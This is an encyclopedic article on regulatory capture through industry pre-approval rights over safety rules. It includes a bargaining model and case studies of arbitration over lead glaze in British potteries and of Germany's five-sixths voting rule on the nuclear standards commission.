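# Regulatory capture through industry pre-approval rights over safety rules

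## What a pre-approval right is and how it can capture a regulator

A pre-approval right is the power of an industry's own organisation to approve or block a safety rule before it takes effect. The power can come from a law, a contract or settled practice. Usually, a public agency writes the binding rules that limit the dangers of work, products and industrial plant, and the firms that must obey them can only argue, lobby and sue. From 1891, British employers in dangerous trades could take new safety rules to arbitration. North American power companies now vote on reliability rules for the electricity grid before a public agency approves them. Several American proposals of 2026 would give an industry-backed body a role in regulating artificial intelligence (AI).

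Critics of these arrangements fear regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Industries can also capture a regulator through campaign money, threats of litigation and jobs for departing officials. A pre-approval right, by contrast, is part of the rulemaking procedure itself. It is lawful and often public, and it remains in place when a new head takes over the agency.

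Three more familiar kinds of influence fall short of a pre-approval right. Lobbying is persuasion, and an agency can ignore it. Consultation obliges the agency to listen. Under the American "notice and comment" procedure, for example, an agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then decides. A purely advisory committee has a stronger claim on the agency's attention, because the law may require the agency to ask for its opinion, but the agency can still reject its advice. In practice, an industry has a pre-approval right if its refusal kills a rule, stalls it or passes the decision to someone else, but not if the agency can go ahead anyway.

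The right comes in several forms, and many real systems combine them:

- A veto, where no rule takes effect without the industry body's consent.
- A blocking minority, a share of votes large enough to stop a decision but too small to make one. If a rule needs two thirds of the votes, anything over one third will do.
- An exclusive right to draft. Only the industry body may propose a text, and the agency must accept it or remand it, that is, send it back without being able to change it, as happens with American electricity reliability rules.
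- A right to force arbitration, by which objecting firms can take a rule out of the agency's hands and put it before an arbitrator.
- Reserved seats for industry on the committee that writes the rule. These amount to a pre-approval right only if the committee actually decides, and if the seats suffice to block it.
- Statutory deference to industry standards. The law tells the agency to rely on a voluntary standard (a technical rule written by a private body, binding only if a law or contract adopts it) before it makes a rule of its own.
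- Informal prior consent. No legal text grants the industry anything, but officials have learned not to publish a rule until the industry has agreed to it.

### From lobby to advisory organ

An advisory organ is a body whose advice is a built-in step in making official rules. A lobby can become one without bribery or anyone planning it.

The change starts when officials draft rules that the industry will approve, because a rejected draft is wasted work. Officials sometimes do this even for an industry with no formal power. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes a case from 2000, when the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was preparing to publish the mercury content of various foods. The tuna industry lobbied, and an FDA official later admitted that staff had drawn their three danger categories so that canned tuna fell into the lowest, to protect its market share. Officials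 have a much stronger reason to do this when the industry can block a rule outright.

Officials have to ask the industry what it will approve, and it makes sense to bargain before the draft is public, when they can change it without embarrassing anyone. How often this happens is hard to establish because private conversations leave few records, but court dockets offer indirect evidence. In *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, Parrillo (2025) searched for lawsuits that regulated industries brought against the main American health-and-safety agencies between 2013 and 2021. Meat processors, drugmakers, carmakers, airlines, makers of children's products and nuclear operators rarely sued, while coal mines, power companies and trucking firms sued routinely. Lawsuits were rare where companies expected to deal with the same agency indefinitely and their commercial interests matched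 its mission. These companies tended to seek influence in less open and less hostile ways. This pattern is consistent with informal prior consent, but some companies may simply want the rules, as an airline might because its business depends on public trust in flying.

The industry body then begins to supply the drafts and the data, because it employs the engineers and the agency is short of staff. Reiss says about 4,000 inspectors oversee every aircraft in the United States, and cites an estimate that federal meat inspectors have two seconds for each poultry carcass. She also repeats a claim, taken from another scholar's article, by a critic of a Department of Transportation rule on dangerous cargoes. The critic said railroad lobbyists provided the text of the rule, which let railroads choose their own routes after weighing cost and other factors. This secondhand claim proves little by itself,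 but an industry supplying the text of its own rule is the natural end point of this stage.

Outsiders see the rule only after the agency has settled the text with an industry body that can block it. They may have a full legal right to comment, but every change risks reopening that bargain. According to studies that Reiss cites, businesses take part more than anyone else even in ordinary consultations, because their stake is large and outlasts other people's interest. Where the industry also holds a pre-approval right, an outsider with a good objection is a nuisance to both the agency and the industry body.

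In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He wrote that such a commission would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older, and would stand as a barrier between the companies and the public. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it proves only what one interested observer predicted.

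### What the right is worth: a worked example

A model of spending referenda shows how much the outcome depends on who can make a proposal and what happens if it is rejected. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and alone decides which budget to put to the voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback budget already set by law takes effect. Voters who would prefer a moderate budget will then accept a large one if the fallback is bad enough, such as no money for the schools at all.

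The same reasoning applies to safety rules. Suppose a rule's strictness is measured on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10. The existing rule is at 2 and serves as the fallback, staying in force unless the two sides agree on a new one. The industry's ideal is 3 and the regulator's is 8. Each side prefers whichever rule is nearer its ideal, so for a rule *x*, the industry wants to minimize |*x* − 3| and the regulator wants to minimize |*x* − 8|.

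A regulator acting alone sets 8. Now give the industry a veto. The existing rule is one point from the industry's ideal, so the industry will accept anything no more than one point away, which means anything from 2 to 4. The regulator picks the strictest rule in that range and gets 4. (At exactly 4 the industry is indifferent, and the model assumes that an indifferent voter says yes.)

Suppose instead that the industry drafts the rule and the regulator can only accept or remand it. The industry proposes its own ideal, 3. The regulator dislikes it but accepts, because 3 is five points from the regulator's ideal of 8 and the existing rule is six points away.

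Finally, suppose the regulator has a backstop power, which lets it write the rule itself if the industry body fails to act or acts badly. Using the power takes time and staff and may lead to a lawsuit, a burden the regulator considers as bad as losing 2 points of strictness. Writing its own rule at 8 is then worth as much to the regulator as accepting an industry rule at 6, so the industry must offer 6. It will do so because the alternative is 8.

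| Arrangement | Who proposes | What follows a refusal | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator acts alone | Regulator | Nobody can refuse | 8 |
| Industry veto | Regulator | The old rule, 2, stays | 4 |
| Industry drafts, regulator accepts or remands | Industry | The old rule, 2, stays | 3 |
| Industry drafts, regulator holds a backstop power at a cost of 2 | Industry | Regulator sets 8 and bears the cost | 6 |

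With these numbers, choosing between a veto and a drafting right changes the result by one point, while the backstop power changes it by three. (The backstop is added here; Romer and Rosenthal's voters have no such option.) The backstop is worth less to the regulator the more burdensome it is to use. At a burden of 4, the industry need offer only 4. At 5 or more, the threat has no effect, because the regulator would rather accept the industry's 3 than use the power. A backstop power that requires years of hearings can therefore produce the same rule as no backstop at all.

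The fallback matters as much. Romer and Rosenthal show that the worse it is for the side that must answer yes or no, the more the proposer can extract. In their example, Oregon school districts could levy without a vote only a sum tied to their 1916 spending. Their model predicts that, other things equal, districts with a low 1916 base will later spend more than the others, because their voters face a worse fallback. They had not yet tested this when they wrote.

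In the safety case, if the industry had a veto and the fallback were 0, the regulator could get a rule of 6, because the industry itself wants some rule. Any existing rule between 3 and 8 would stay in place, because every possible change would hurt one side and either side can block it. If refusal meant that the product could not be sold at all, which can be treated as a fallback of 10, the regulator would get its 8 despite the veto.

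The model covers a single decision in which everyone knows what everyone else wants. In practice, the industry knows its own costs better than the regulator does, which favours the industry further. If it could persuade the regulator that it would refuse anything above 3, a veto alone would get it the same rule as the exclusive right to draft. The model also assumes that an industry has a single preference, always for less strictness than the regulator wants. The best-known economic theory of regulation started from the opposite case.

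### When influence amounts to capture

Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) analysed regulation as something with a demand and a supply. The state can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, and an industry can gain from all of these powers, especially when they keep competitors out. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His explanation, according to ProMarket (2021), came from the collective-action theorist Mancur Olson. A compact group of producers can organise and pay for political influence more easily than a mass of ill-informed consumers can. As Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have identified him with it ever since.

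Later economists softened the claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, the tests needed to prove a new drug safe and effective burden a small innovator more than an established company. If big firms dominate an industry body with pre-approval rights, it may approve a strict rule because their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, so strictness alone does not rule out capture.

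Carpenter and Moss go further and reject Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's true purpose from who gained by it. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners always finds some. One of their examples is the American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Large textile firms stopped asking for changes once they had met the limits, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but the rule might equally have lasted because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public liked it.

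In place of this they propose a three-part test. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulation should:

- give an account of the public interest in the matter, definite enough for others to show that it is wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted, and meant to act, to bring the shift about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

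Showing that an industry had a motive and benefited is not enough to prove intent and action. Carpenter and Moss admit that this high standard may cause people to miss real cases. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished American airline regulator that they consider the closest to a full demonstration, they find the third part hard to prove.

The strictness example does not pass the test as it stands, because the drop from 8 to 4 is a shift towards the industry but is a shift away from the public interest only if 8 was right. A nervous regulator might want 8 where the best rule, with all costs counted, is 5, and then the veto leaves the rule one point below the best level instead of four. For the third part of the test, a formal veto or vote leaves a record, which should make industry action easier to prove than it is with ordinary lobbying. But once officials have learned to write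 only what will pass, the industry may never need to refuse anything, and the record will show only agreement. Evidence of action and intent must then come from an earlier date, when the industry obtained the right or first used it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Capture is weak when industry influence lowers the net benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. A rule of 4 where 8 would have been best is probably a case of weak capture, and calls for repair more than abolition. They use the term "corrosive capture" when an industry succeeds in making rules or enforcement less strict, unlike in Stigler's case, where an industry acquires rules to keep rivals out. Most fears about safety rules concern corrosive capture.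 When it is strong, the remedy is usually a better regulator, since removing the rules would take the industry's weakening of them even further.

### The case for letting industry in

Reiss disputes the assumption behind these arguments that keeping the industry at a distance would lead to better rules. She argues that a close relationship between agency and industry gives the agency information that only the industry has, improves compliance, and provides early warning of unintended harm a rule might cause.

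Reiss's main example is aviation. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has waived penalties for airlines and their staff in return for reports of safety problems. According to one study, they have filed about 900,000 reports, providing information that no inspector could have gathered. Fatal accidents became much rarer over the same decades, but she does not credit the programme with this, because so much else changed as well. She also uses the FAA as a warning. In 2007 many Southwest Airlines aircraft were found to be in violation of an FAA safety order. An inspector had apparently raised concerns as early as 2003, but officials on close terms with the airline let it keep flying the planes and told it in advance about inspections.

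She acknowledges that an industry that must agree to a rule will probably agree to less than the rule's supporters want, and that its data will tend to make it look good. She suggests that a close relationship between agency and industry works best where the agency is too poor to manage alone, victims are visible enough to cause an outcry, and credible sanctions are available if needed. These are proposals for research, and her article contains no new data.

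Her three benefits do not include speed, though defenders of industry rule-making might be expected to add it. Her argument also does not support a veto. The FAA obtained its 900,000 reports by waiving penalties, and it kept issuing safety orders on its own authority. Industry can warn of unforeseen harm just as well in a consultation as in a vote. Only the compliance argument gives some support to pre-approval, since firms can be expected to follow a rule they have consented to. Even then, the gain depends on how much the regulator had to weaken the rule to win their consent.

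In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite accepted that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture and even corruption. According to Reiss, they proposed that a public-interest group join the agency and the industry as an equal when they negotiate and enforce rules. Rival groups would compete for this role, which was meant to stop the industry from capturing the group that held it.

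Reiss doubts that a suitable group will always exist. The pilots' union cares about air safety, but it also wants profitable airlines and more jobs. A group needs money and staff to follow a technical negotiation for years, and competition for the seat requires several such groups. Adding a third party also causes delay and may revive the hostility that cooperation was meant to end.

Giving the public a seat changes the rule only if the industry also loses its power to block alone. If a public-interest group whose ideal is 9 on the strictness scale receives a veto alongside the industry's, the result is still 4, because the rule still needs the industry's consent. If the regulator, the industry and the group instead decide by majority, and any of them can propose a text, the rule moves to the middle position, the regulator's 8, because both the regulator and the group prefer it to anything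 the industry could offer.

### Four questions for every case

Pre-approval arrangements differ in many details, but the same four questions help compare them. The first is whether the industry body may draft rules, vote on them, object to them, or only be consulted. The second is what happens if it refuses. The old rule may stay in force, an arbitrator may decide, or the agency may impose its own rule, as the American securities regulator can when it amends the rules of private bodies in the stockbroking trade. The third is who else has a vote, and whether they could pass a rule over the industry's opposition. The fourth, what happened to the rules and to safety, is the hardest to answer. Researchers can compare dated rule texts with earlier drafts, but accident rates rise and fall for many reasons, and there is no text to compare if an agency never dared to propose a rule.

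## Dangerous trades in Britain, 1891 to 1903: employers' right to take safety rules to arbitration

When a British factory owner took a safety rule to arbitration, the Home Office, which ran factory inspection, could not override the decision. The hardest test of this right came in the potteries of north Staffordshire, where lead in the glaze poisoned hundreds of workers a year.

### The procedure for special rules

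Under the *Factory and Workshop Act 1891*, as the Irish Statute Book prints it, a "special rule" for a dangerous trade came into force in these steps:

1. The Home Secretary certified that a machine, process or kind of manual labour was dangerous or injurious to health.
2. The chief inspector of factories sent the occupier (the person or firm running the factory) a notice proposing rules that he thought reasonably practicable.
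3. The occupier had 21 days to object in writing. If he did not, the rules took effect.
4. If he suggested changes, the Home Secretary had to consider them and could accept them.
5. If the two sides still disagreed, the dispute went to arbitration, and the rules took effect in whatever form the award gave them.

Each side had 14 days to name an arbitrator. The act excluded anyone who worked in the factory or had an interest in it, but not other people from the same trade. The two arbitrators chose an umpire before they began, and if they failed to make an award in time, he made the final decision. If one side named nobody, the other side's arbitrator could decide alone, so an owner could not block a rule by refusing to take part. He could still delay it, however, and might get it weakened. Any later amendment gave him a new right to object.

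Each occupier held the right separately. The potteries had a Manufacturers' Association that negotiated for the trade, but the act gave it no role.

Workers had no standing either, although the rules bound them and a worker who broke one could be fined up to £2. The *Factory and Workshop Act 1895* improved their position slightly by allowing the arbitrators or umpire to appoint someone to represent them if they applied. The arbitrators or umpire could require security for costs first, and decided how far the representative could take part. He could be liable for costs as if he were a party, but he had no say in choosing the arbitrators and no vote on the award.

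### Fans and dust, 1891 to 1894

The potters had helped to bring their own trade under the act. According to Sutherland's *On the Dangerous Processes in the Potting Industry* (1901), the original bill dealt mainly with textiles, and the potters' leaders went to London to lobby for its extension. The members of Parliament they won over included Sir Henry James, who later, as Lord James of Hereford, became the umpire in the dispute over lead.

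The Home Office declared pottery dangerous almost at once and drafted rules on overalls, washing, meals and the removal of dust. Some manufacturers objected, especially to installing fans in old buildings, which they said was impracticable and would close many works. To avoid arbitration, a junior minister, G. W. E. Russell, brought employers and workers together in April 1894. He said the employers seemed to consider anything expensive impracticable. A leading employer agreed, and said that a practicable measure must be within a man's means.

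Some 470 manufacturers accepted the rules that came out of this conference. About 100 others, mostly china makers in the town of Longton, went to arbitration and won what Sutherland, a duchess who supported reform, calls slight verbal advantages. They had hoped that "other means" than fans would satisfy the inspectors, but the right to arbitrate made little difference to whether fans were installed. By 1901, Sutherland writes, every factory in Longton had mechanical fans. The owners' forecast of closures proved wrong, and she believed that no factory had stopped work for even a day to install the fans.

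### The fight over lead glaze

The 1894 rules did little about lead poisoning. Potters dipped their ware in a liquid glaze that usually contained raw lead, such as white lead, which dissolves easily in the body. Workers took it in mainly as dust from dried glaze, and it caused colic, paralysis of the hands and sometimes death. Most of the lead can be made insoluble by "fritting", which means melting it with silica into a glassy solid and grinding that up. Among the glazes tested in *Lead poisoning and lead absorption* (Legge and Goadby, 1912), one made with raw lead contained 19.4 per cent lead, all of it soluble. A fritted glaze contained 13.9 per cent lead, but the soluble part came to only 1.5 per cent.

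In May 1898 the Home Secretary asked T. E. Thorpe, head of the Government Laboratory, and Thomas Oliver, a physician and expert on lead poisoning, to find out whether the pottery trade needed raw lead. In their 1899 report, as Sutherland summarises it, they concluded that manufacturers could glaze about seven-tenths of their output without lead and use fritted lead for the rest. They wanted a total ban on raw lead, the removal of women and young people from lead work, and regular medical inspection of the men.

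The manufacturers resented outsiders teaching them their business. Their association told the Home Secretary that it was willing to adopt fritted lead, given time, but that abolishing lead was out of the question. The Home Office then asked for less than its experts had recommended. In December 1899 it told manufacturers to stop using raw lead within six months, a deadline it later extended to January 1901. It also indicated that within another two years it might limit soluble lead to 2 per cent of the glaze. It set no limit on the total amount of lead. When Sutherland wrote, the association had "practically accepted" the resulting rule of summer 1900, apart from a few exceptions for minor operations.

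The dispute still went to arbitration. Lord James made two awards, and Hansard (1904), the record of parliamentary debates, dates the resulting rules to 30 December 1901 and 28 November 1903. After the first hearing, an MP asked the government to refund the manufacturers' heavy costs in view of "the breakdown of the Home Office case". The Home Secretary, C. T. Ritchie, replied that whether the case had broken down was a matter of opinion, and that the award required the manufacturers to pay their own costs (Hansard, 1902).

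As a compromise, Lord James had suggested exempting firms from some of the other rules if their glaze contained little soluble lead. Ritchie told the Commons that at that stage of the arbitration such an exemption needed the manufacturers' agreement, which he had failed to get (Hansard, 1902). The Home Office therefore needed their consent even to relax the rules for them. In April 1902 it published draft supplementary rules that individual manufacturers could propose if they gave undertakings about lead (Hansard, 1902). By late July only nineteen firms held exemptions that depended on lead, and sixteen of those were for leadless glaze (Hansard, 1902).

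After the second award, the code had a standard of 5 per cent soluble lead. Legge and Goadby describe this as the condition for lighter rules on medical examinations and on employing women and young people, although a minister's summary in Hansard (1906) makes it sound like a limit for the whole trade. Figures in Hansard (1905) support Legge and Goadby's account, since only 56 of the 476 factories under the rules used glazes that met the standard. Thirteen of the 56 used no lead at all, and only two kept all their glazes to the 2 per cent that the Home Office had once had in mind.

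| Measure | What the Home Office or its experts wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lead | No further use after mid-1900, later January 1901 | Potters were still mixing it into glaze in 1912 |
| Soluble lead | A possible limit of 2 per cent within two more years | An optional standard of 5 per cent, which 56 of 476 factories met in 1905 |
| Leadless glaze | Freedom from some rules for firms that used it | Sixteen firms had exemptions by July 1902 |
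| Medical inspection of men | Thorpe and Oliver recommended it in 1899 | It began in 1904 |

Almost four years passed between the Home Office's notice of December 1899 and the second award. The compromise also affected government purchasing. The Office of Works, which bought china and earthenware for public buildings, had insisted on leadless glaze, but by 1906 it was accepting lead-glazed goods that met the award's standard, because leadless ware had attracted few competitive bids and cost much more. The reforming MP Sir Charles Dilke suspected that manufacturers were combining to keep the price of leadless ware high, but the minister said he had no evidence of it.

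### Did lead poisoning fall?

Legge was the government's medical inspector of factories, and his book with Goadby gives the reported cases for the pottery industry across the United Kingdom.

| Year | Men | Women | Total | Cases per 1,000 lead workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 128 | 121 | 249 | 37 |
| 1900 | 95 | 105 | 200 | 30 |
| 1901 | 57 | 49 | 106 | 16 |
| 1902 | 40 | 47 | 87 | 13 |
| 1903 | 43 | 54 | 97 | 14 |
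| 1904 | 39 | 67 | 106 | 16 |
| 1905 | 36 | 48 | 84 | 13 |
| 1906 | 47 | 60 | 107 | 16 |
| 1907 | 52 | 51 | 103 | 15 |
| 1908 | 56 | 61 | 117 | 17 |
| 1909 | 28 | 30 | 58 | 8 |

There were 77 cases in 1910 and 92 in 1911. The rates up to 1905 are approximate because they all use the 1904 workforce count, regardless of how many workers there were in each year.

Cases fell by 57 per cent between 1899 and 1901, before any of Lord James's rules came into force. Over the next seven years, the annual total ranged from 84 to 117 with no downward trend, so the awards cannot explain the main improvement. The improvement may have begun before 1899, since Sutherland reports 1,085 cases in the Potteries district alone from 1896 to 1898, or about 360 a year.

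She gave much of the credit to the periodic medical examination of women, which removed those whom doctors found unfit. Such examinations can reduce the number of cases without reducing the lead in the air. They also place the burden on the worker who loses her job, and Sutherland notes that the manufacturers encouraged restrictions on their workpeople while resisting restrictions on themselves. S. King Alcock, a doctor from the pottery town of Burslem, suggested paying wages to suspended workers, according to *Lead Poisoning* (1902), a report in the journal *The Hospital*. But examinations of women cannot explain the fall in the men's figures. These fell by 55 per cent between 1899 and 1901, almost as much as the women's, and doctors did not begin examining the men until 1904.

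A likelier cause is that manufacturers began to switch to fritted lead under the threat of a ban. Sutherland says they were doing so gradually in the year before she wrote. If so, the Home Office got some of what it wanted just by proposing the ban, well before the award.

The state of trade also affected the number of lead poisoning cases. When cases rose again, Winston Churchill, then Home Secretary, pointed out that factories were busier at the time (Hansard, 1911). A minister asked to explain the sudden drop in 1909 found it difficult to name a cause (Hansard, 1910). The official count also missed some cases. Doctors had to report lead poisoning from 1895, but a correspondent of *The Times* accused those in the Potteries of seeing it everywhere. *The "Times" on Lead Poisoning* (1898), also in *The Hospital*, replied that the chief inspector believed the doctors' certificates understated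 the problem.

### Why Parliament abandoned arbitration

Parliament had voted to replace the arbitration procedure before Lord James made his first award. In March 1900 the Home Secretary, Sir Matthew White Ridley, introduced a bill to end what he called "the objectionable system of arbitration" (Hansard 1900). His successor, Ritchie, introduced a similar bill a year later, which became the Factory and Workshop Act 1901.

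The complaint was partly about administration. In a debate on the second bill, a speaker objected that the old law allowed different rules for factories in the same industry with the same conditions, and that every occupier had a separate appeal (Hansard, 1901). The potteries were an example. In addition to Lord James's awards, another arbitrator, Chester Jones, made awards for certain factories in 1902 and 1904 (Hansard, 1904).

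Under the new system the Home Office would publish draft regulations and allow time for objections. Once made, the regulations would apply to every factory using the dangerous process, apart from any stated exceptions. Employers could still be heard, but the Home Secretary, under the control of Parliament, would make the final decision instead of an arbitrator. How much of a hearing employers should get was still in dispute. One MP, in Hansard (1901), welcomed the end of a system that critics had denounced every year for a decade. But he disliked the clause on inquiries and thought the Home Secretary's own inquiry would be enough.

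The change turned a pre-approval right into consultation. It came too late for the lead dispute, which continued under the old procedure until the second award. The repeal of the old arbitration sections could not take effect until a further government order set the date, and no Home Secretary had made one by April 1909.

### Capture or the best available bargain

According to History of OSH's *Reading List*, Peter Bartrip's *The Home Office and the Dangerous Trades* was the first in-depth study of occupational health in Britain in this period. Barbara Harrison and Carolyn Malone have also written about these trades, especially the women who worked in them. The main difficulty in judging the Home Office is separating what the manufacturers prevented from what was never practicable.

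Some of the evidence fits Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The manufacturers plainly acted to weaken the rules, and the final standard was looser than the proposed one. The Home Office, however, does not look captured. It commissioned outside experts, published a report that infuriated the industry, then fought an arbitration and asked Parliament to take away the industry's right to arbitrate. The manufacturers won their concessions through the arbitration procedure, without having to win over the officials.

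Whether those concessions harmed the public depends on how far Thorpe and Oliver were right. They were probably too optimistic about leadless glaze. Legge and Goadby report that a Home Office committee appointed in 1908 found that many articles could be made without lead. It also found that in other classes of ware, leadless glaze would produce enough faulty pieces to raise costs or lose important markets. Some patterns and colours could not yet be made without lead. On this evidence, a general ban on lead in 1900 would have been a mistake, and the Home Office never proposed one.

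The case for leaving raw lead in use is much weaker. Thorpe and Oliver had found that fritted lead already worked in ordinary production, and the manufacturers' association had said in 1899 that its members would adopt it. The association mainly asked for time, but in 1905 most factories still did not meet the low-solubility standard.

The best argument for the compromise is the distribution of the poisoning. Between 1904 and 1908, 377 of the 550 factories making earthenware, china and tiles had no reported cases, while 22 factories accounted for 194 of the 517 cases. Legge and Goadby thought the scale and speed of production mattered most. A ban on raw lead would have affected many firms with no recorded poisoning, and stricter control of dust in the worst factories might have prevented more poisoning. Some of the 377 may have employed too few people in lead work for a case to be likely.

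## Nuclear safety in Germany and Japan: a voting rule and an informal veto

British pottery owners fought the Home Office over rules it had already drafted, but the nuclear industries of Germany and Japan got involved earlier. German reactor builders and operators have had votes since 1972 on the commission that writes detailed technical standards, and either group can block a standard if its members vote together. Japanese power companies had no vote, but before the Fukushima accident of 2011 their trade association bargained with regulators over rules not yet issued.

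### Germany's five-sixths rule

Germany's Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA) turns general safety requirements into detailed engineering standards for areas such as reactor cores, electrical systems and radiation protection. The federal interior ministry set it up in 1972, and it later moved to the environment ministry (BMU, later BMUV).

Five groups hold equal shares of the KTA's votes: manufacturers and builders, operators, the federal and state authorities, the technical experts who assess plants, and a mixed group of other bodies. The mixed group, which represents wider public concerns, includes labour unions and liability insurers, according to *Nuclear Safety Standards Commission (KTA)* (2018), a page by BASE, the federal office that houses the KTA's staff. Specialists in subcommittees draft each standard, and the KTA adopts it only if five sixths of the members approve.

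Each of the five groups has 20 per cent of the votes, so the other four together have 80 per cent, short of the 83.3 per cent they need. The ministry, BMUV, also concludes in *Safety Standards of KTA* that nobody can outvote a united group. The commission was larger in 2004, according to a government report printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, but the balance between the groups was the same.

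| | 2004 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 35 |
| Votes per group | 10 | 7 |
| Votes needed to adopt a standard | 42 | 30 |
| Votes available if one whole group refuses | 40 | 28 |
| Votes sufficient to block | 9 | 6 |

A group can therefore block a standard even if one of its members votes for it. The industry has two vetoes, one for manufacturers and one for operators, though their interests can differ. A manufacturer may gain from a standard that requires operators to buy new equipment. The authorities also have a veto, so the industry cannot loosen a standard without their agreement.

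If a group blocks a new standard, the old one stays. KTA standards are not binding by themselves, but German law treats them as expert opinions given in advance. An operator who meets the relevant standard has generally taken the precautions the law requires, so an old standard can protect an operator from demands for better precautions.

BMUV notes that the KTA's procedure leaves the powers of lawmakers and licensing authorities untouched. In a background paper on its own rules, BMU (2012) adds that the Atomic Energy Act obliges the authorities to work from current science and technology even if the written rules have not been updated. They can attach new safety conditions to an existing licence. They must revoke the licence if a plant seriously endangers its workers or the public and the danger cannot be removed within a reasonable time.

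Together, these powers give the authorities a fallback, but using it is laborious. An authority that wants more than the old standard requires has to make its case plant by plant, against an operator who can cite a text adopted by a commission on which the authorities themselves sit.

### What the rule did to revisions

The number of finished standards is only a rough measure of the veto's effect. *Nuclear Safety Standards Commission of the Federal Republic of Germany*, an early account in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, lists a programme of 112 standards, of which the KTA had approved and published 45. The programme now has 97. Of these, 88 still apply after 2022, and the KTA has stopped revising the other nine. The drop from 112 to 97 does not prove that anyone vetoed 15 standards, because the KTA may have merged some and dropped others once Germany stopped building reactors.

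A count of vetoes could also understate the operators' influence. The KTA's mandate covers only subjects on which experts from the industry, the authorities and the assessment bodies are already coming to agree, so a proposal that the operators dislike may never become a draft, let alone reach a vote.

Even so, the KTA kept its texts more current than the ministry did. The ministry's general safety rules dated mostly from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Germany was still licensing new plants. The ministry acknowledged in 2012 that these rules needed modernising, while the KTA had regularly updated its detailed standards. The ministry could revise the general rules without an operator's vote, so the five-sixths requirement cannot explain why they became outdated.

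The KTA may have kept working partly because operators also want current standards. In a dispute with an authority, an operator is better protected by having met a recent standard than a scientifically outdated one. In November 2022, when Germany had three reactors running, the KTA was still adopting revisions, including changes to the standards on protecting plant workers from radiation. The ministry announced these changes in BMUV's *Bekanntmachung von sicherheitstechnischen Regeln des Kerntechnischen Ausschusses* (2023), dated 13 June 2023, after the last three reactors had closed.

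### The promise of 2000

The operators obtained a broader assurance outside the KTA. On 14 June 2000 the government of Social Democrats and Greens, which wanted to end nuclear power, reached an agreement with the energy companies VEBA, VIAG, RWE and Energie Baden-Württemberg. The agreement limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce (Bundesregierung 2000). The limit was the reactor's average annual output in its five best years of the 1990s, plus 5.5 per cent, multiplied by the years left in a 32-year life. A reactor with an average of 10 terawatt-hours and 12 years left would have received 126.6 terawatt-hours.

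In return, the government promised that for the rest of the plants' lives it would take "no initiative" to change the safety standard required by law or the "safety philosophy" behind it. It also guaranteed undisturbed operation to any operator who met the legal requirements. Both sides agreed that the plants had a high level of safety by international comparison.

Under the agreement, the companies would also discuss the implementing bill with the government before the cabinet considered it. A working group of three company and three government representatives, chaired by the head of the Chancellery, would normally review progress once a year. If the ministry developed its guide for periodic safety reviews further, it would involve the operators, the state governments and its expert commission on reactor safety.

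None of this gave the companies a formal veto over safety rules, but a minister who proposed stricter ones would have exposed the government to accusations of breaking its word and might have endangered a phase-out it badly wanted. This comes close to informal prior consent, except that both sides put it in writing and published it.

The scope of the promise is open to argument. German law ties the required level of safety to the state of science and technology, which keeps advancing. The ministry could argue that updating a rule merely maintains "this safety standard". The operators could answer that a promise to leave the underlying philosophy alone must rule out some changes. In its 2004 report, the government assured parliament that from the start of the talks it had ruled out any reduction in safety, but this does not answer the complaint that it had promised not to demand more.

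The companies also made concessions. They in effect accepted an end date, and safety reviews every ten years became a legal duty, except for plants due to close within three years of their review date. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (2001), the bill that put the agreement into law, had the stated aim of keeping safety high until the plants closed.

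An annex on RWE's Biblis A reactor shows how slowly the authorities' ordinary powers could produce results. The state of Hesse ordered safety upgrades there in March 1991. More than nine years later, the Bundesumweltministerium (2000) repeated in its declaration to RWE that upgrades and a proper emergency system were necessary if the reactor was to run for several more years. The ministry was still examining whether the plant could operate safely until certain upgrades were in place. Part of the work remained undone even though the operator had no vote on Hesse's order.

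### New requirements from the ministry

Despite the promise, the ministry began rewriting its general rules in 2003. Its experts worked outside the KTA, led by GRS, a technical organisation that does most of its work for the federal government. The ministry also obtained opinions from its reactor safety commission and negotiated the text with the state authorities, which supervise the plants.

In 2009 the ministry and five states with nuclear plants agreed to test the draft alongside the old rules. The states reported on the trial by the end of 2010, and the experts then revised the text again. The final version is dated 22 November 2012 and appeared two months later as BMU's *Sicherheitsanforderungen an Kernkraftwerke* (2013).

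The new rules were stricter. Plants now needed enough electricity to run emergency measures for ten hours without outside help, while the earlier requirement for batteries had been about two hours. For the first time, they also needed a second, different way to remove heat from spent fuel pools. Instruments had to keep measuring pressure, temperature and radiation in the reactor system even under extreme conditions. But the rules did not reopen existing licences, and the states would decide in later proceedings what each plant had to change.

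Nine years is a long time for rules that the ministry could write alone. The ministry attributes the delay to the trial, the expert reviews and the talks with the states, and does not mention opposition from the operators. This omission proves little, because a ministry has little reason to publicize such opposition. The operators had good reason to object, since they could recover the cost of an upgrade only from the shrinking amount of electricity they had left to sell.

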